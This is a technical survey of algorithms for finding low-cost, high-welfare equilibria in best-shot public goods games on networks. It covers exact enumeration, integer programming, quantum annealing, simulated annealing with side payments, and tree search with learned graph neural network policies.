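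If d + 1 is always the same number b, the search ends in at most b^(n/b) equilibria. This is largest for b = 3, which gives 3^(n/3), or about 1.44ⁿ. J. W. Moon and Leo Moser proved in 1965 that no network has more maximal independent sets than this. A network of separate triangles reaches the bound, because each triangle needs exactly one contributor, which can be any of its three members. All of these equilibria have n/3 contributors, so with equal costs they have the same welfare, and the choice between them is unimportant even though there are many.

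For 100 players, 3^(n/3) is about 8 × 10¹⁵. A computer that processed a billion equilibria per second would need about three months for 100 players and about 2 × 10¹⁵ years for 200.

An algorithm that searches only for the smallest equilibrium can skip options that cannot lead to it. Gaspers and Liedloff (2010), in *A Branch-and-Reduce Algorithm for Finding a Minimum Independent Dominating Set*, gave the first algorithm faster than enumeration, with a running time of 1.3569ⁿ. They also showed that it takes at least 1.3247ⁿ steps on some networks, so a better analysis could not lower the first figure much. *Fast algorithms for min independent dominating set* (2009) gives an algorithm that takes 2^(0.424n) steps, and Haraguchi cites a later version that takes 2^(0.417n). For 100 players, the later version takes about 4 × 10¹² steps, some 2,000 times fewer than enumeration, although all these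 figures omit polynomial factors.

### Integer programming

In practice it is often faster to give the problem to a general-purpose solver. Let xᵢ be 1 if player i contributes and 0 otherwise, and let cᵢ be that player's cost. The solver minimises the total cost Σcᵢxᵢ subject to two families of constraints:

- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every link between players i and j, so that no two contributors are linked;
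- xᵢ + Σxⱼ ≥ 1 for every player i, where the sum runs over i's neighbours, so that everyone has access.

The solver first lets each xᵢ take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the problem into a linear program, which is easy to solve and whose optimum is a lower bound on the cost of the best equilibrium. The solver then picks a variable and splits the problem into two cases, one with the variable fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. It computes a new bound for each case and abandons any case whose bound is no better than the cost of the best equilibrium found so far.

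On a network where everyone has d links, setting every xᵢ to 1/(d + 1) satisfies all the constraints, and with equal costs the lower bound is n/(d + 1) contributors. For the regular network of 20 players, this is 20/5 = 4, so any equilibrium with four contributors must be optimal, and there is no need to check the other 127 equilibria. On large random networks with four links per player, the bound is 20% of players while the estimated minimum is 22.3%, and a solver has to close that gap case by case.

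Kapunac (2024), in *Integer Linear Programming Models and Greedy Heuristic*, tested this approach on a more general problem that also assigns weights to links. The commercial solver CPLEX found an optimal solution, and proved it optimal, for every network of 100 players. It took an average of 35 seconds on the hardest group of these networks. It took about a second or less on those where the players' weights far exceed the links' weights, which are the instances most like the best-shot game.

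At 500 players, whether CPLEX can solve the problem in time depends heavily on the structure of the network. On networks with links placed at random, it solved none of the groups within its 25-minute limit. Where players' weights dominated, the better of Kapunac's two formulations left a lower bound 14% to 31% below the best total found. Kapunac also placed players at random points in a square and linked those who were close together. On these networks, the same formulation solved every instance with 500 players, in about 12 seconds or less on average, and all but three of the 30 with 1,000. These networks resemble the example of towns that share fire brigades with nearby towns.

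Solving time also depends on the network's density. In Haraguchi's tests on random networks of 100 to 200 players, CPLEX took longest when between 10% and 40% of all possible links were present.

Darvariu and colleagues consider enumeration impractical beyond very small networks, and they compare their methods with the true optimum only for 15 players. Their largest networks have 100 players, but Kapunac's results suggest that integer programming could have found the optimal welfare for those too.

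On larger networks, a method that finds good equilibria without proving them optimal may do better than a solver. Haraguchi's local search starts from an equilibrium and looks for a free rider who could replace two contributors. The free rider must be linked to both contributors and to everyone else who would lose access if those two stopped contributing. On random networks of 1,000 players with 10% of possible links, these swaps reduced the average number of contributors from 44.6 to 37.4. Adding swaps that replace three contributors with one or two reduced it to 35.4.

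On a standard test network with 2,000 players, a fuller version of this search found an equilibrium with 32 contributors within 200 seconds. The best equilibrium CPLEX found in an hour had 48. Those 50% more contributors lower welfare only from 0.992 to 0.988 at c = 1/2, because so few players contribute in either equilibrium.

Researchers also continue to develop exact solvers for the minimum dominating set problem, which drops the constraint that no two contributors be linked. *Exact Optimization for Minimum Dominating Sets* (2025) compares new algorithms based on linear programming with five earlier ones, with a limit of five hours per run. If costs are equal, a planner who could enforce contributions would choose a solution to this problem. The size of that solution is also a lower bound on the number of contributors in equilibrium, but the bound can be weak. In the network with two hubs,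 the bound is 2, while the best equilibrium has 11 contributors.

### A quantum method that finds the costliest equilibrium

*Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* (Di Gregorio, Ferrannini and Fissore, 2025) proposes finding equilibria with a quantum computer made of neutral atoms. Each atom represents a player, and atoms within a certain distance of each other count as linked. Lasers can raise an atom to a highly excited state, called a Rydberg state, which represents contributing. Excited atoms repel each other so strongly at close range that, in practice, two linked atoms cannot both be excited. The lasers are tuned so that, apart from this repulsion, each excited atom lowers the system's energy. The lowest-energy state therefore has as many excited atoms as possible with no two of them linked, so the excited atoms form a *maximum* independent set.

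Every maximum independent set is maximal, so the method finds an equilibrium of the best-shot game. But this equilibrium has the most contributors, so it is the worst equilibrium when costs are equal. On a star, the method would have all the outer players contribute instead of the centre.

Di Gregorio and colleagues call the equilibria with the most contributors noteworthy because they minimise free riding. In the best-shot game, though, free riding saves money. Di Gregorio and colleagues use the payoff of Bramoullé and Kranton, in which a player benefits from every further contribution nearby, so the equilibrium with the most contributors can be the best one.

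Retuning the lasers so that excited atoms raise the energy would not produce the smallest equilibrium, because the lowest-energy state would then have no excited atoms. The repulsion between atoms only prevents linked players from both contributing, and no term raises the energy when a player lacks access. Maximising the number of contributors also ensures access, but minimising it would require an additional term for each player's whole neighbourhood.

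The authors tested the method by simulating the quantum hardware on an ordinary computer, with 1,000 runs on each of two small networks. One network has five equilibria, only one of which is a maximum independent set, and that set was the most frequent result. The other has four equilibria, all maximum independent sets, and they were the four most frequent results. An ordinary computer can find an arbitrary equilibrium of this game almost immediately, so the difficulty of finding Nash equilibria, which the authors give as their motivation, does not arise here. The hard problem their method addresses is finding the largest independent set.

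## Simulated annealing and side payments

Integer programming and local search need a list of who is linked to whom. Dall'Asta and colleagues propose a mechanism for a planner who has no such list and can see only who contributes. The planner repeatedly induces one free rider to contribute, waits for the other players to adjust, and keeps or undoes the result. Levit and colleagues instead let the players pay one another. Payments can stabilise profiles that are not equilibria of the original game, and some of these have higher welfare than any equilibrium.

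### Inducing one free rider at a time

The mechanism starts from any equilibrium and repeats three actions at each step t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. The planner picks a free rider at random and induces them to contribute, for instance by covering their cost.
2. The other players revise one at a time until nobody wants to switch.
3. If the number of contributors has not risen, the planner keeps the new equilibrium. If it has risen by m, the planner keeps it with probability t^(−κm) and otherwise uses incentives to make the players who switched go back.

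This is a form of simulated annealing, a search method in which the planner sometimes accepts a worse equilibrium in order to leave one that no single step improves. The cooling constant κ sets how quickly the planner stops accepting worse equilibria. With κ = 1, the probability of accepting an equilibrium with one extra contributor is 1/10 at step 10 and 1/100 at step 100.

Take a network of 17 players in which a hub has eight neighbours. Six of these are outer players with no other links. The other two, A and B, each have four outer players of their own. This network has five equilibria:

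| Who contributes | Contributors |
|---|---|
| A, B and the hub's six outer players | 8 |
| The hub and all eight outer players of A and B | 9 |
| A, B's four outer players and the hub's six | 11 |
| B, A's four outer players and the hub's six | 11 |
| All 14 outer players | 14 |

Suppose eight players contribute and the planner induces the hub to join them. All eight are neighbours of the hub, so they stop. The outer players of A and B then lose access and start contributing. The new equilibrium has nine contributors, and the planner keeps it with probability t^(−κ).

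### Why the players always settle

Dall'Asta and colleagues prove that the players always settle in a new equilibrium, and that only players within two links of the induced player, i, switch. Player i was a free rider, so it had at least one contributing neighbour. All such neighbours stop contributing because i now provides the good, and i's other neighbours continue to abstain.

When a neighbour of i stops contributing, some of that neighbour's other neighbours, two links from i, may lose access and start contributing. They start only if none of their neighbours contributes, so nobody has to stop in response and the changes spread no further. Once none of i's neighbours contributes, i wants to continue even without the incentive, so the planner needs to pay i only until then.

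A third lemma states that the planner can get from any equilibrium to any other by repeating such steps. If the current equilibrium is not the target, some player contributes in the target but not now, because the contributors in each equilibrium form a maximal independent set and one such set cannot lie strictly inside another. The planner induces this player to contribute, and the player's neighbours then abstain, as they do in the target.

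Later steps do not change what these players do. The planner induces only the target's other contributors, who are not linked to the first contributor, and the first contributor's neighbours keep their access. Each step therefore puts at least one more of the target's contributors permanently in place, so there are at most as many steps as contributors in the target.

### The convergence claim and a counterexample

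Let N be the number of equilibria and Δ the difference between the largest and smallest numbers of contributors in equilibrium. Dall'Asta and colleagues conclude that if κ is below 1/(NΔ), the mechanism ends in a best equilibrium with probability 1 as t goes to infinity. They rely on a theorem from Stuart and Donald Geman's 1984 paper on image restoration. As Dall'Asta and colleagues restate it, the theorem covers any process that can reach every state from every other, and the third lemma shows that the mechanism can.

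But this condition is not enough, and the 17-player network is a counterexample. The best equilibrium has nine free riders, one of whom is the hub. The chance of moving to the equilibrium with nine contributors is therefore t^(−κ)/9 per step.

Returning to the best equilibrium is harder. The best route is to induce A or B, and the planner picks one or the other with probability 1/4. If it picks A, the hub and A's outer players stop contributing and the hub's outer players start. There are then 11 contributors, two more than before, and the planner accepts this increase with probability t^(−2κ). From there, the mechanism is about equally likely to move to the best equilibrium or return to the one with nine contributors, so the chance of getting back to the best equilibrium is about t^(−2κ)/8 per step.

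As t grows, returns to the best equilibrium become rare much faster than departures from it. When κ is below the bound (1/30 here), the probability of being in the best equilibrium is eventually about (9/8)·t^(−κ) times that of being in the one with nine contributors. This ratio tends to 0, so the mechanism converges to the wrong equilibrium. Faster cooling does not guarantee the best equilibrium either. For κ up to 1, the mechanism never settles there, and for κ above 1, it can freeze in either of the two.

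The Gemans' original theorem concerns a process that changes one pixel at a time, and each change can be undone in a single step. Inducing a player to switch, however, can cause other players to switch in turn, and no single step may reverse all of those switches.

The planner can repair the mechanism by recording the best equilibrium seen so far. A route from any equilibrium to the best one need not visit the same equilibrium twice, so it has at most N − 1 steps, each adding at most Δ contributors. Around step t, the probability of following the whole route is at least some constant times t^(−κ(N − 1)Δ). If κ is below 1/(NΔ), the exponent is greater than −1 and these probabilities sum to infinity, so the mechanism eventually visits the best equilibrium with probability 1. A planner who keeps a record doesn't need to cool at all, because with κ = 0 the mechanism keeps moving among all the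 equilibria forever.

### How slow the cooling would be

The convergence claim has little practical use even where it holds. The 20-player regular network with 128 equilibria has a spread of 4, so the bound on κ is 1/512. The table shows how often the planner would accept one extra contributor on this network, with κ at the bound and with faster cooling.

| κ as a multiple of the bound | κ | Acceptance at step 1,000,000 | Step at which acceptance falls to 1% |
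|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 97% | 10^1024 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 76% | about 10^102 |
| 100 | 0.195 | 7% | about 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 1.95 | practically 0 | 11 |

At the bound, the planner still chooses almost at random after a million steps. Given the network, a computer could find the best equilibrium with certainty by checking all 2²⁰ profiles, which is also about a million.

The bound shrinks quickly as networks grow. For 100 players with four links each, the entropy formula gives about 56 billion equilibria, and the spread is about 20. The step number at which acceptance falls to 1% then has about two trillion digits.

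A planner who does not know the network does not know N or Δ. If the planner knows only that there are 20 players, they could use the largest possible values, 1,458 equilibria and a spread of 18. This gives a bound of about 1/26,000, some 50 times lower than the bound from the true N and Δ.

### Simulations with faster cooling

Dall'Asta and colleagues therefore tested values of κ from 10 to 1,000 times the bound. They generated 50 regular networks of 20 players, in which each player had four links, and 50 scale-free networks of the same size, in which players averaged four links. For each network they listed all equilibria and computed the probability of moving from each one to every other. They stopped each run when the equilibrium had not changed for 10,000 steps, or after ten million steps.

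On the regular networks, at least half the runs ended in a best equilibrium even with the fastest cooling, at 1,000 times the bound. As the table shows, a planner cooling this fast rejects practically every increase after about a dozen steps, so the mechanism accepts little besides improvements and moves between equilibria of equal size. On the scale-free networks, fewer than half the runs found a best equilibrium at this speed. Convergence took about equally long on both kinds of network.

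A trap is a suboptimal equilibrium from which the planner can reach a better one only by first accepting a worse one. Only 6% of equilibria on the scale-free networks are traps, compared with almost 28% on the regular networks. But ending in a trap can be much worse on a scale-free network, because the trap can have many more contributors than the best equilibrium, whereas on a regular network it typically has only slightly more.

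Traps around a hub, such as the equilibrium with nine contributors in the 17-player network, are also hard to leave. If the planner induces one of the hub's outer players to contribute, the hub stops and its other five outer players must start, which raises the total from nine to 14. With κ = 1, the chance that the planner accepts this increase at step 10 is 1 in 100,000. On a regular network with four links per player, a contributor who stops leaves at most three players without access, apart from the induced player.

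Choosing the players with the most links does not reliably avoid these traps. In the scale-free network with 48 equilibria, Dall'Asta and colleagues found a best equilibrium in which a player with ten links free-rides, while two of the four contributors have only three links each.

Even on these small networks, the stopping rule is demanding if the players are people. Dall'Asta and colleagues suggest the mechanism for a firm that wants its employees to share cars. At one inducement per day, 10,000 steps without a change would take 27 years. They also point out that the planner could infer the links from the players' reactions and choose more carefully whom to induce. This seems more useful, since a planner who has learned a network this small can compute the best equilibrium.

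Darvariu and colleagues later used the mechanism as a baseline, with constants between 10 and 10,000, and found that 10 worked best in every setting. They did not try lower values because the method was already slow. In the original simulations, the numbers from 10 to 1,000 were multiples of the bound. If Darvariu and colleagues used these numbers as values of κ itself, their planner would have accepted one extra contributor with a probability of only 0.1% at the second step, so their baseline would hardly have annealed.

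### Payments between players

The annealing planner pays players temporarily to move them from one equilibrium to another. Lasting payments between players can support profiles that are not equilibria without them. In the earlier network with two linked hubs, for example, welfare is highest when both hubs contribute, but either hub could save c by stopping. The ten outer players linked to that hub would then lose access to the good, so they have reason to pay the hub to continue.

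Levit, Komarovsky and colleagues (2015), in *Tradeoffs between Incentive Mechanisms in Boolean Games*, work out when such payments are possible. Before the game, players promise payments that depend on the outcome. After it, they pay only what they promised for the outcome that occurred. Payments can stabilise an outcome if it meets two conditions:

- No player lacks access to the good when they could secure it by switching.
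- The players who want to stay can afford to pay those who want to switch. What the former would lose by switching, added up, must be at least what the latter would gain.

If both hubs contribute, each of the 20 outer players would lose c by also contributing, so together they can pay up to 20c, but the hubs need only 2c. If all players are linked and all contribute, everyone wants to stop and nobody is willing to pay. Levit and colleagues show that taxes are stronger than payments because they can stabilise any outcome that meets the first condition. In this example, though, the extra outcomes that taxes allow are wasteful, so a planner who cares about welfare would not want them.

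Komarovsky, Levit and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Boolean Games Equilibria*, give a procedure that starts from any profile and finds both a stable outcome and the payments. It assumes that all players have the same cost c. Say that a free rider depends on a contributor who is their only contributing neighbour. The procedure has three parts:

1. Every player without access starts contributing.
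2. A contributor stops if another neighbour contributes and nobody depends on them. This continues until there are no such contributors left.
3. Each remaining contributor who has a contributing neighbour receives c in total, split equally among the players who depend on them. If there are d of these, each pays c/d.

Players make these payments only if everybody plays the prescribed action. With two hubs and c = 1/2, each outer player pays 0.05 and has utility 0.95. The hubs recover their whole cost and have utility 1. A hub that stopped contributing would save 1/2 but lose payments of 1/2, so it would gain nothing. An outer player who contributed would reduce its utility to 1/2. Welfare is 0.955, compared with 0.75 in the best equilibrium without payments, and fairness rises from 0.833 to 0.996.

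The procedure takes quadratic time and never lowers welfare. A player who starts contributing in the first part gains 1 − c, one who stops in the second part gains c without depriving anyone of the good, and payments only move utility between players. Some players can still end up with less than they started with. For example, if both hubs contribute from the beginning, each outer player's utility falls from 1 to 0.95, although that profile would not have lasted without payments.

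On a star where the centre and one outer player contribute, best response can lead to the worst equilibrium, but the procedure avoids this. With 100 players, for example, the centre cannot stop contributing because the other 98 players depend on it. The outer contributor stops instead, which gives the best equilibrium and needs no payments.

Levit and colleagues extend the guarantee to the general game, in which players also benefit when several neighbours contribute. Their method turns any starting profile into a stable outcome with welfare at least as high.

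In their experiments, best response alone ended below the starting welfare, but this probably depends on the payoffs or the starting profiles. In the best-shot game with c = 1/2 and four links per player, a profile in which everyone contributes with probability 1/2 has an average welfare of 0.719. Every equilibrium on such a network has a welfare of at least 0.75, so best response would improve on this start. In the general game, a player who stops contributing may leave neighbours worse off even if they have another contributor nearby. Darvariu and colleagues tested both methods on the best-shot game and found that, on scale-free networks with equal costs, average welfare was 0.757 with payments and 0.691 with best response.

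Payments can support the highest possible welfare even when players' costs differ. Suppose a contributor has a contributing neighbour and needs compensation. If the total cost of the players who depend on this contributor were lower than the contributor's cost, they could all contribute instead, and welfare would rise. At the highest welfare, their total cost is therefore at least the contributor's cost. They can share the compensation in proportion to their own costs, and none of them pays more than they would by contributing.

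### Equilibria of a different game

If payoffs include the promised transfers, both hubs contributing is an equilibrium. It is not an equilibrium of the original best-shot game, because the two hubs are linked. Darvariu and colleagues note that payoff transfers need not produce a maximal independent set, and they evaluate the result by the players' utilities.

The procedure produces a minimal dominating set, meaning that everyone has access, and if any contributor stopped, they or a player who depends on them would lose it. Every maximal independent set is a minimal dominating set, but so are many other sets. With equal costs, payments therefore change the planner's problem from finding the smallest independent dominating set to finding the smallest dominating set.

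Finding the smallest dominating set is still NP-hard, but it is much easier to approximate. A greedy method repeatedly adds the player who gives access to the most players still without it. If nobody has more than d links, this uses at most 1 + ln(d + 1) times the minimum number of contributors. The procedure can then stabilise the result without adding contributors.

For equilibria without payments, Halldórsson's theorem rules out any comparable guarantee. In the network of 40,030 players built from a logical formula, the best such equilibrium has at least 1,010 contributors if the formula cannot be satisfied. With payments, 20 contributors are enough, because the "true" and "false" players of all ten variables can contribute together.

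However, side payments do not remove the original game's equilibria. The payments are made at only one outcome, and no player can reach it from one of these equilibria by switching alone. With two hubs, the equilibria with 11 and 20 contributors all remain. Players who start at one of them need a way to coordinate a move to the outcome with payments.

The promises must also be binding, since an outer player would rather not pay once the hub has contributed. Players might not make these promises unprompted. If no other outer player offers anything, a single one has to cover the hub's entire cost, which is no better than contributing alone. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, a 2005 paper by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, shows that when players choose their own binding offers, the outcome is not always efficient, even with complete information and costless contracts. The procedure of Komarovsky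 and colleagues avoids this problem by prescribing the payments.

Another weakness of that procedure on large networks is that one player's switch cancels every payment, however far away. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, study payments that depend only on whether the recipient keeps to the prescribed strategy. They show that such payments can support the highest welfare in any game whose payoffs are sums of separate two-player games. The best-shot game is not of this kind, because a second contributing neighbour adds nothing. For finite games in general, their result requires a mediator who turns both the payments and the prescribed strategies into binding offers.

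## Tree search and learned policies

A planner can build an equilibrium of the best-shot game by adding one player at a time, but the quality of the equilibrium can depend on the order. Darvariu and colleagues look for a good order, first with tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, and then with a neural network trained to imitate the search.

### Adding one contributor at a time

The planner starts from an empty set of contributors. At each move, it adds one player who is neither in the set nor linked to anyone in it. The planner scores the set only when it is maximal, meaning that no such players remain. The score can be welfare, fairness or anything else that depends on the finished set.

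Every finished run is therefore an equilibrium, however badly the planner chooses. The planner can always reach the best equilibrium, because its contributors are not linked to one another and adding one never rules out the rest. They can join in any order, so each of them is a correct first move.

However, the planner cannot undo a wrong move. Suppose five players, A to E, are in a row. If the planner adds B first, D and E are still permitted, and adding either one completes an equilibrium with two contributors. If the planner adds C first, it must also add A and E, which makes three contributors. If it adds A first, adding D next gives two contributors, while adding C or E next leads to three. At c = 1/2, welfare is 0.8 with two contributors and 0.7 with three.

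### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of a move by completing the set many times and averaging the scores. It stores a tree whose root is the current set and whose branches are possible moves. For each move in the tree, it records how many simulations have used that move and their average score. A simulation has four parts:

1. Starting from the current set, follow moves that are already in the tree, using the formula below to choose between them.
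2. At the first set with an untried move, make that move and add it to the tree.
3. Complete the set by adding permitted players at random, and score the result.
4. Update the count and the average of every move in the tree that this simulation used.

The formula, known as UCT, selects the move with the highest value of

average score + b·√(ln V / v),

where V is the number of simulations that have passed through the present set, v is the number that continued with this move, and b is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search uses the move and grows slowly while the search uses others.

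In the row of five players, let b = 0.1. The first five simulations try each first move once. Suppose the random completions give 0.7 for A and C and 0.8 for B, D and E. The next three simulations go to B, D and E, which are tied for the highest value. B and D score 0.8 again, as they always do. The simulation through E happens to add A next, which forces C and scores 0.7. The search now has these values:

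| First move | Simulations | Average score | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.700 | 0.144 | 0.844 |
| B | 2 | 0.800 | 0.102 | 0.902 |
| C | 1 | 0.700 | 0.144 | 0.844 |
| D | 2 | 0.800 | 0.102 | 0.902 |
| E | 2 | 0.750 | 0.102 | 0.852 |

The ninth simulation goes to B or D. E has a lower average even though B and E together form one of the best equilibria. If the search returns to E often enough, it will mostly select B next, and E's average will rise towards 0.8.

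Darvariu and colleagues allow 20n simulations per move, which is 100 for this row. The planner then commits to a move, typically the one with the most simulations. If that move is B, a new search begins with B already in the set, and only D and E can be added. Both lead to welfare of 0.8, so the planner adds either one and the run ends.

Two hundred simulations are too many for a game with four equilibria, but the number of simulations grows far more slowly than the number of equilibria. With 100 players, the planner runs 2,000 simulations per move, or 50,000 in total if the finished set has 25 contributors. A random network of this size with four links per player has about 56 billion equilibria, so the search samples fewer than one in a million of them.

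On a star with 100 players, best response in random order almost never leads the centre to contribute. Tree search finds the better equilibrium within its first 100 simulations. These try each player once as the first contributor, and only the run that starts with the centre reaches that equilibrium.

Random completions can also mislead the search, as they do on the 17-player network where simulated annealing fails. In the network's best equilibrium, the eight contributors are A, B and the hub's six outer players, while the four outer players of A and the four of B free-ride. If the hub goes first, every completion has nine contributors. If A goes first, there is a 1/5 chance that B comes up before all four of its outer players. The completion then has eight contributors; otherwise it has 11, so the average is 10.4.

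The hub therefore looks like the better first move when judged by random completions alone, although choosing it rules out the best equilibrium. The tree search corrects this if it returns to A often enough to try B next, because every completion after A and B has eight contributors. If b is too small, the search may commit to the hub before this happens. A planner can guard against such mistakes by recording the best equilibrium found in any simulation, which is also how the annealing mechanism is repaired.

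### A policy that imitates the search

Tree search starts from scratch on every network, so Darvariu and colleagues also train a policy, a rule that picks the next player without running simulations. They call the technique graph imitation learning.

The policy uses a graph neural network, which assigns each player a vector (a list of numbers) and revises it over several rounds. Darvariu and colleagues use a design called structure2vec. In its basic form, each round replaces player i's vector hᵢ with

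max(0, W₁xᵢ + W₂Σhⱼ),

where xᵢ lists the known features of player i and the sum runs over i's neighbours. Training sets the numbers in the matrices W₁ and W₂. All players share these matrices, so the same policy works on networks of any size.

In a simplified version, every player in the 17-player network starts with the number 1 and in each round replaces it with the sum of their neighbours' numbers. After one round, everyone has their number of links: 8 for the hub, 5 for A and B, and 1 for each outer player. After two rounds, the outer players linked to the hub have 8, while those linked to A or B have 5. Players with equally many links can now have different numbers if their neighbours differ.

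The policy computes a target vector from the players' vectors, then ranks the permitted players by their vectors' distance from the target, closest first. Because the target's length is fixed, the policy can handle a number of permitted players that varies between moves and between networks.

For training, the tree search supplies demonstrations. Each one consists of a partial set and the share of simulations that the search devoted to each permitted player. The policy's distances translate into probabilities, with closer players more likely, and training adjusts the policy until these probabilities resemble the shares. A common measure of the mismatch is

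−Σ sᵢ ln pᵢ,

where sᵢ is player i's share and pᵢ the policy's probability.

Suppose the search on the row of five devotes 40% of its simulations to B, 40% to D, 10% to E and 5% each to A and C. A policy that gives everyone 20% has a mismatch of 1.61. A policy that matches the shares exactly has the minimum mismatch, 1.26. The shares contain more information than the search's final move because they show that B and D are equally good.

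Since the matrices do not depend on network size, training can handle each size separately, mix sizes, or move from small networks to large ones (a curriculum). Once trained, the policy needs only one evaluation per contributor instead of 20n simulations, and its results are almost as good as the search's. Its mistakes may lead it to partial sets that no demonstration covered. These mistakes can reduce welfare, but the run still ends in an equilibrium.

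Symmetry limits what the policy can learn. If all players have the same features and the same number of links, they all receive the same vector in every round, so the policy cannot distinguish between them and its first move is arbitrary. In the 20-player regular network with 128 equilibria, only two equilibria have the minimum of four contributors, so at most eight players belong to a best equilibrium. A random first move therefore rules out both at least 60% of the time. After that move, the players' features differ, and the policy can use their positions relative to the first contributor. Tree search avoids this problem because it tests each first move separately.

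### Unequal costs

The main text of the paper by Darvariu and colleagues lists one feature per player, which indicates whether that player is already in the set. The search needs no further features, because it scores finished sets with the players' actual costs. But a policy with only this feature could not respond to differences in cost.

Suppose two linked players have costs of 0.1 and 0.9. Welfare is 0.95 if the first contributes and 0.55 if the second does. The search quickly finds the better option, but a policy whose input shows only which players are in the set gives both players the same vector and has to choose arbitrarily. On larger networks, such a policy could still learn which positions are good on average across the costs in its demonstrations, but it could not adapt to the costs of a particular network. Including each player's cost in xᵢ would remove this limitation.

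### What the approach requires

The planner must know every link, and also the costs if they differ. If a link is missing from the record, the planner could select two linked players, one of whom would then stop contributing. If the record includes a link that does not exist, somebody could be left without access. The annealing mechanism does not need this information.

The approach also requires a game whose equilibria are maximal independent sets. Suppose three players are all linked to one another and each wants to contribute if fewer than two neighbours do. In equilibrium, exactly two of them contribute, but the construction would never select both because they are linked.

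Darvariu and colleagues suggest that their methods apply to a large class of public goods games. This is plausible for tree search in general, which needs only a list of permitted moves and a final score. The guarantee that every run ends in an equilibrium is harder to preserve. A fast rule for permitted moves with this guarantee would be a fast way to find an equilibrium, since any sequence of permitted moves would end in one. In games where deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, no such rule is possible unless P = NP. A search could still penalise profiles that are not equilibria, but it might then finish without finding an equilibrium.

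### Learning without demonstrations

Ahmadi, Shirazi and Bahrak (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Influence Maximization in Social Networks*, do without a search to imitate. Their graph neural network looks for small dominating sets, in which everyone has access but contributors may be linked. It computes a probability pᵢ for every player in a single pass. Training minimises a loss that, for one network, is

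70·(average of pᵢ) + 2·Σqᵢ + 50·(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Here qᵢ is the probability that player i lacks access if each player j contributes independently with probability pⱼ. It is the product of 1 − pⱼ over i and all of i's neighbours. The first term favours small sets, the second favours access, and the third pushes each probability towards 0 or 1. Evaluating this loss requires no solved examples. Ahmadi and colleagues trained on 12,000 artificial networks of 10 to 40 players and used an exact solver only to check the results.

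Minimizing the loss can leave some players without access. On a network of 20 players, each additional contributor adds 70/20 = 3.5 to the loss, while each player who gains access reduces it by 2. Adding a contributor therefore lowers the loss only if at least two players gain access. A final step turns the probabilities into a set of contributors that guarantees access. Ahmadi and colleagues do this in four ways and keep the smallest set.

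One of the four first goes through the players in descending order of probability and adds each one who still lacks access to the set of contributors. This alone would give an equilibrium of the best-shot game. But the next step replaces each contributor who has only one neighbour with that neighbour, which can put two linked players in the set. A last step removes superfluous contributors. On the network with two linked hubs and ten outer players each, these two steps can turn an equilibrium with 11 contributors into the set of both hubs.

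This is an improvement for a planner who can arrange side payments, but one who can't would have to stop after the first step. The planner could account for unequal costs by weighting each pᵢ in the loss by that player's cost and including the cost among the player's features.

### Learning continuous efforts

*BRAID*, by Nowrouzi, Zuo and colleagues (2026), does include costs as features. It predicts equilibria of interdependent security games, in which each player chooses how much to spend on protection and benefits from the neighbours' spending. In the simplest version, player i's best response is to spend 1/cᵢ minus the weighted sum of the neighbours' spending, or zero if that is negative.

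Suppose two players each have a cost of 1 and benefit half as much from the other's effort as from their own. In equilibrium, each provides 2/3. If the first player's cost falls to 0.8, that player provides 1 and the other provides 1/2. Nowrouzi and colleagues test whether their model predicts the equilibrium and such changes, since a planner who designs incentives needs to know both.

The model's structure follows best-response dynamics. In each round, it sums the neighbours' vectors, weighted by link strength, and applies the same learned update to every player, much as if each player moved part of the way towards their best response. *Finite-Agent Stochastic Differential Games on Large Graphs* (2025) also proposes neural networks for games that unfold over time under random disturbances. Their structure is based on the links between players, and some of their components are fixed in advance.

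Training on solved games suits *BRAID* because Nowrouzi and colleagues choose games in which every player provides some effort, and they found only one equilibrium in each game they sampled. The best-shot game has free riders and usually many equilibria. With two linked players, it has two equilibria, each with a different player as the only contributor. If both appear equally often in the training data, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 1/2 for each player. Rounding gives both players the same action, which is not an equilibrium. The step-by-step construction avoids this problem because adding one player to the set of contributors rules out the other.

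## How the methods compare in quality and speed

In 2021, Darvariu and colleagues tested their tree search and learned policy against earlier methods on the best-shot game. This is still the main direct comparison, and no later one seems to have appeared. Their survey, *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), reports that the learned policy outperforms best response, simulated annealing, side payments and simple rules. The 2021 scores only partly support this. When all players have the same cost, annealing does almost as well as tree search, even though the test probably used a version of annealing that hardly ever accepted a worse equilibrium.

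### Design of the test

The games had 15 to 100 players on three kinds of random network:

- In an Erdős–Rényi network, every pair of players is linked with the same probability, so players differ only moderately in their number of links.
- In a Barabási–Albert network, players arrive one at a time and tend to link to those who already have many links. This produces a few hubs and many players with few links.
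- A Watts–Strogatz network starts as a regular ring-like arrangement, and a random process then moves some of the links.

Darvariu and colleagues scored the methods on welfare and fairness in two cost settings, with 100 test games per setting. In one setting every player's cost was 1/2, and in the other costs differed between players. They used ten random seeds because chance affects the results of most methods.

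Two simple rules in the comparison build an equilibrium by adding one permitted player at a time. One picks the player with the most links, and the other the player with the lowest cost. On a star with equal costs, the first rule finds the best equilibrium in one move. It fails on the 17-player network described earlier, where it starts with the hub and ends with nine contributors instead of eight. On a ring, every player has two links, so the number of links doesn't distinguish between players.

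The cheapest-player rule is no better than random order when all costs are equal. When costs differ, it can succeed where picking the best-connected player fails, and vice versa. In a star whose centre has cost 0.9 and whose three outer players have cost 0.1 each, picking the cheapest player leads to a better equilibrium than picking the best-connected one. If all four costs are close to 1/2, picking the best-connected player usually leads to the better equilibrium.

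### Welfare with equal costs

When the cost of contributing is 1/2 for every player, welfare is 1 minus half the share of players who contribute, so that share is 2(1 − welfare). The table gives welfare and the share of contributors for three of the methods.

| Method | Welfare, Erdős–Rényi | Contributors | Welfare, Barabási–Albert | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | about 0.865 | 27% | about 0.69 | 62% |
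| Simulated annealing | about 0.905 | 19% | about 0.795 | 41% |
| Tree search | about 0.91 | 18% | about 0.795 | 41% |

Most of the improvement comes from using a search method, whether annealing or tree search, rather than from the choice between the two. On Barabási–Albert networks, both reduce the number of contributors by about a third compared with best response. On Erdős–Rényi networks, tree search produces one percentage point fewer contributors than annealing, which raises welfare by only 0.005.

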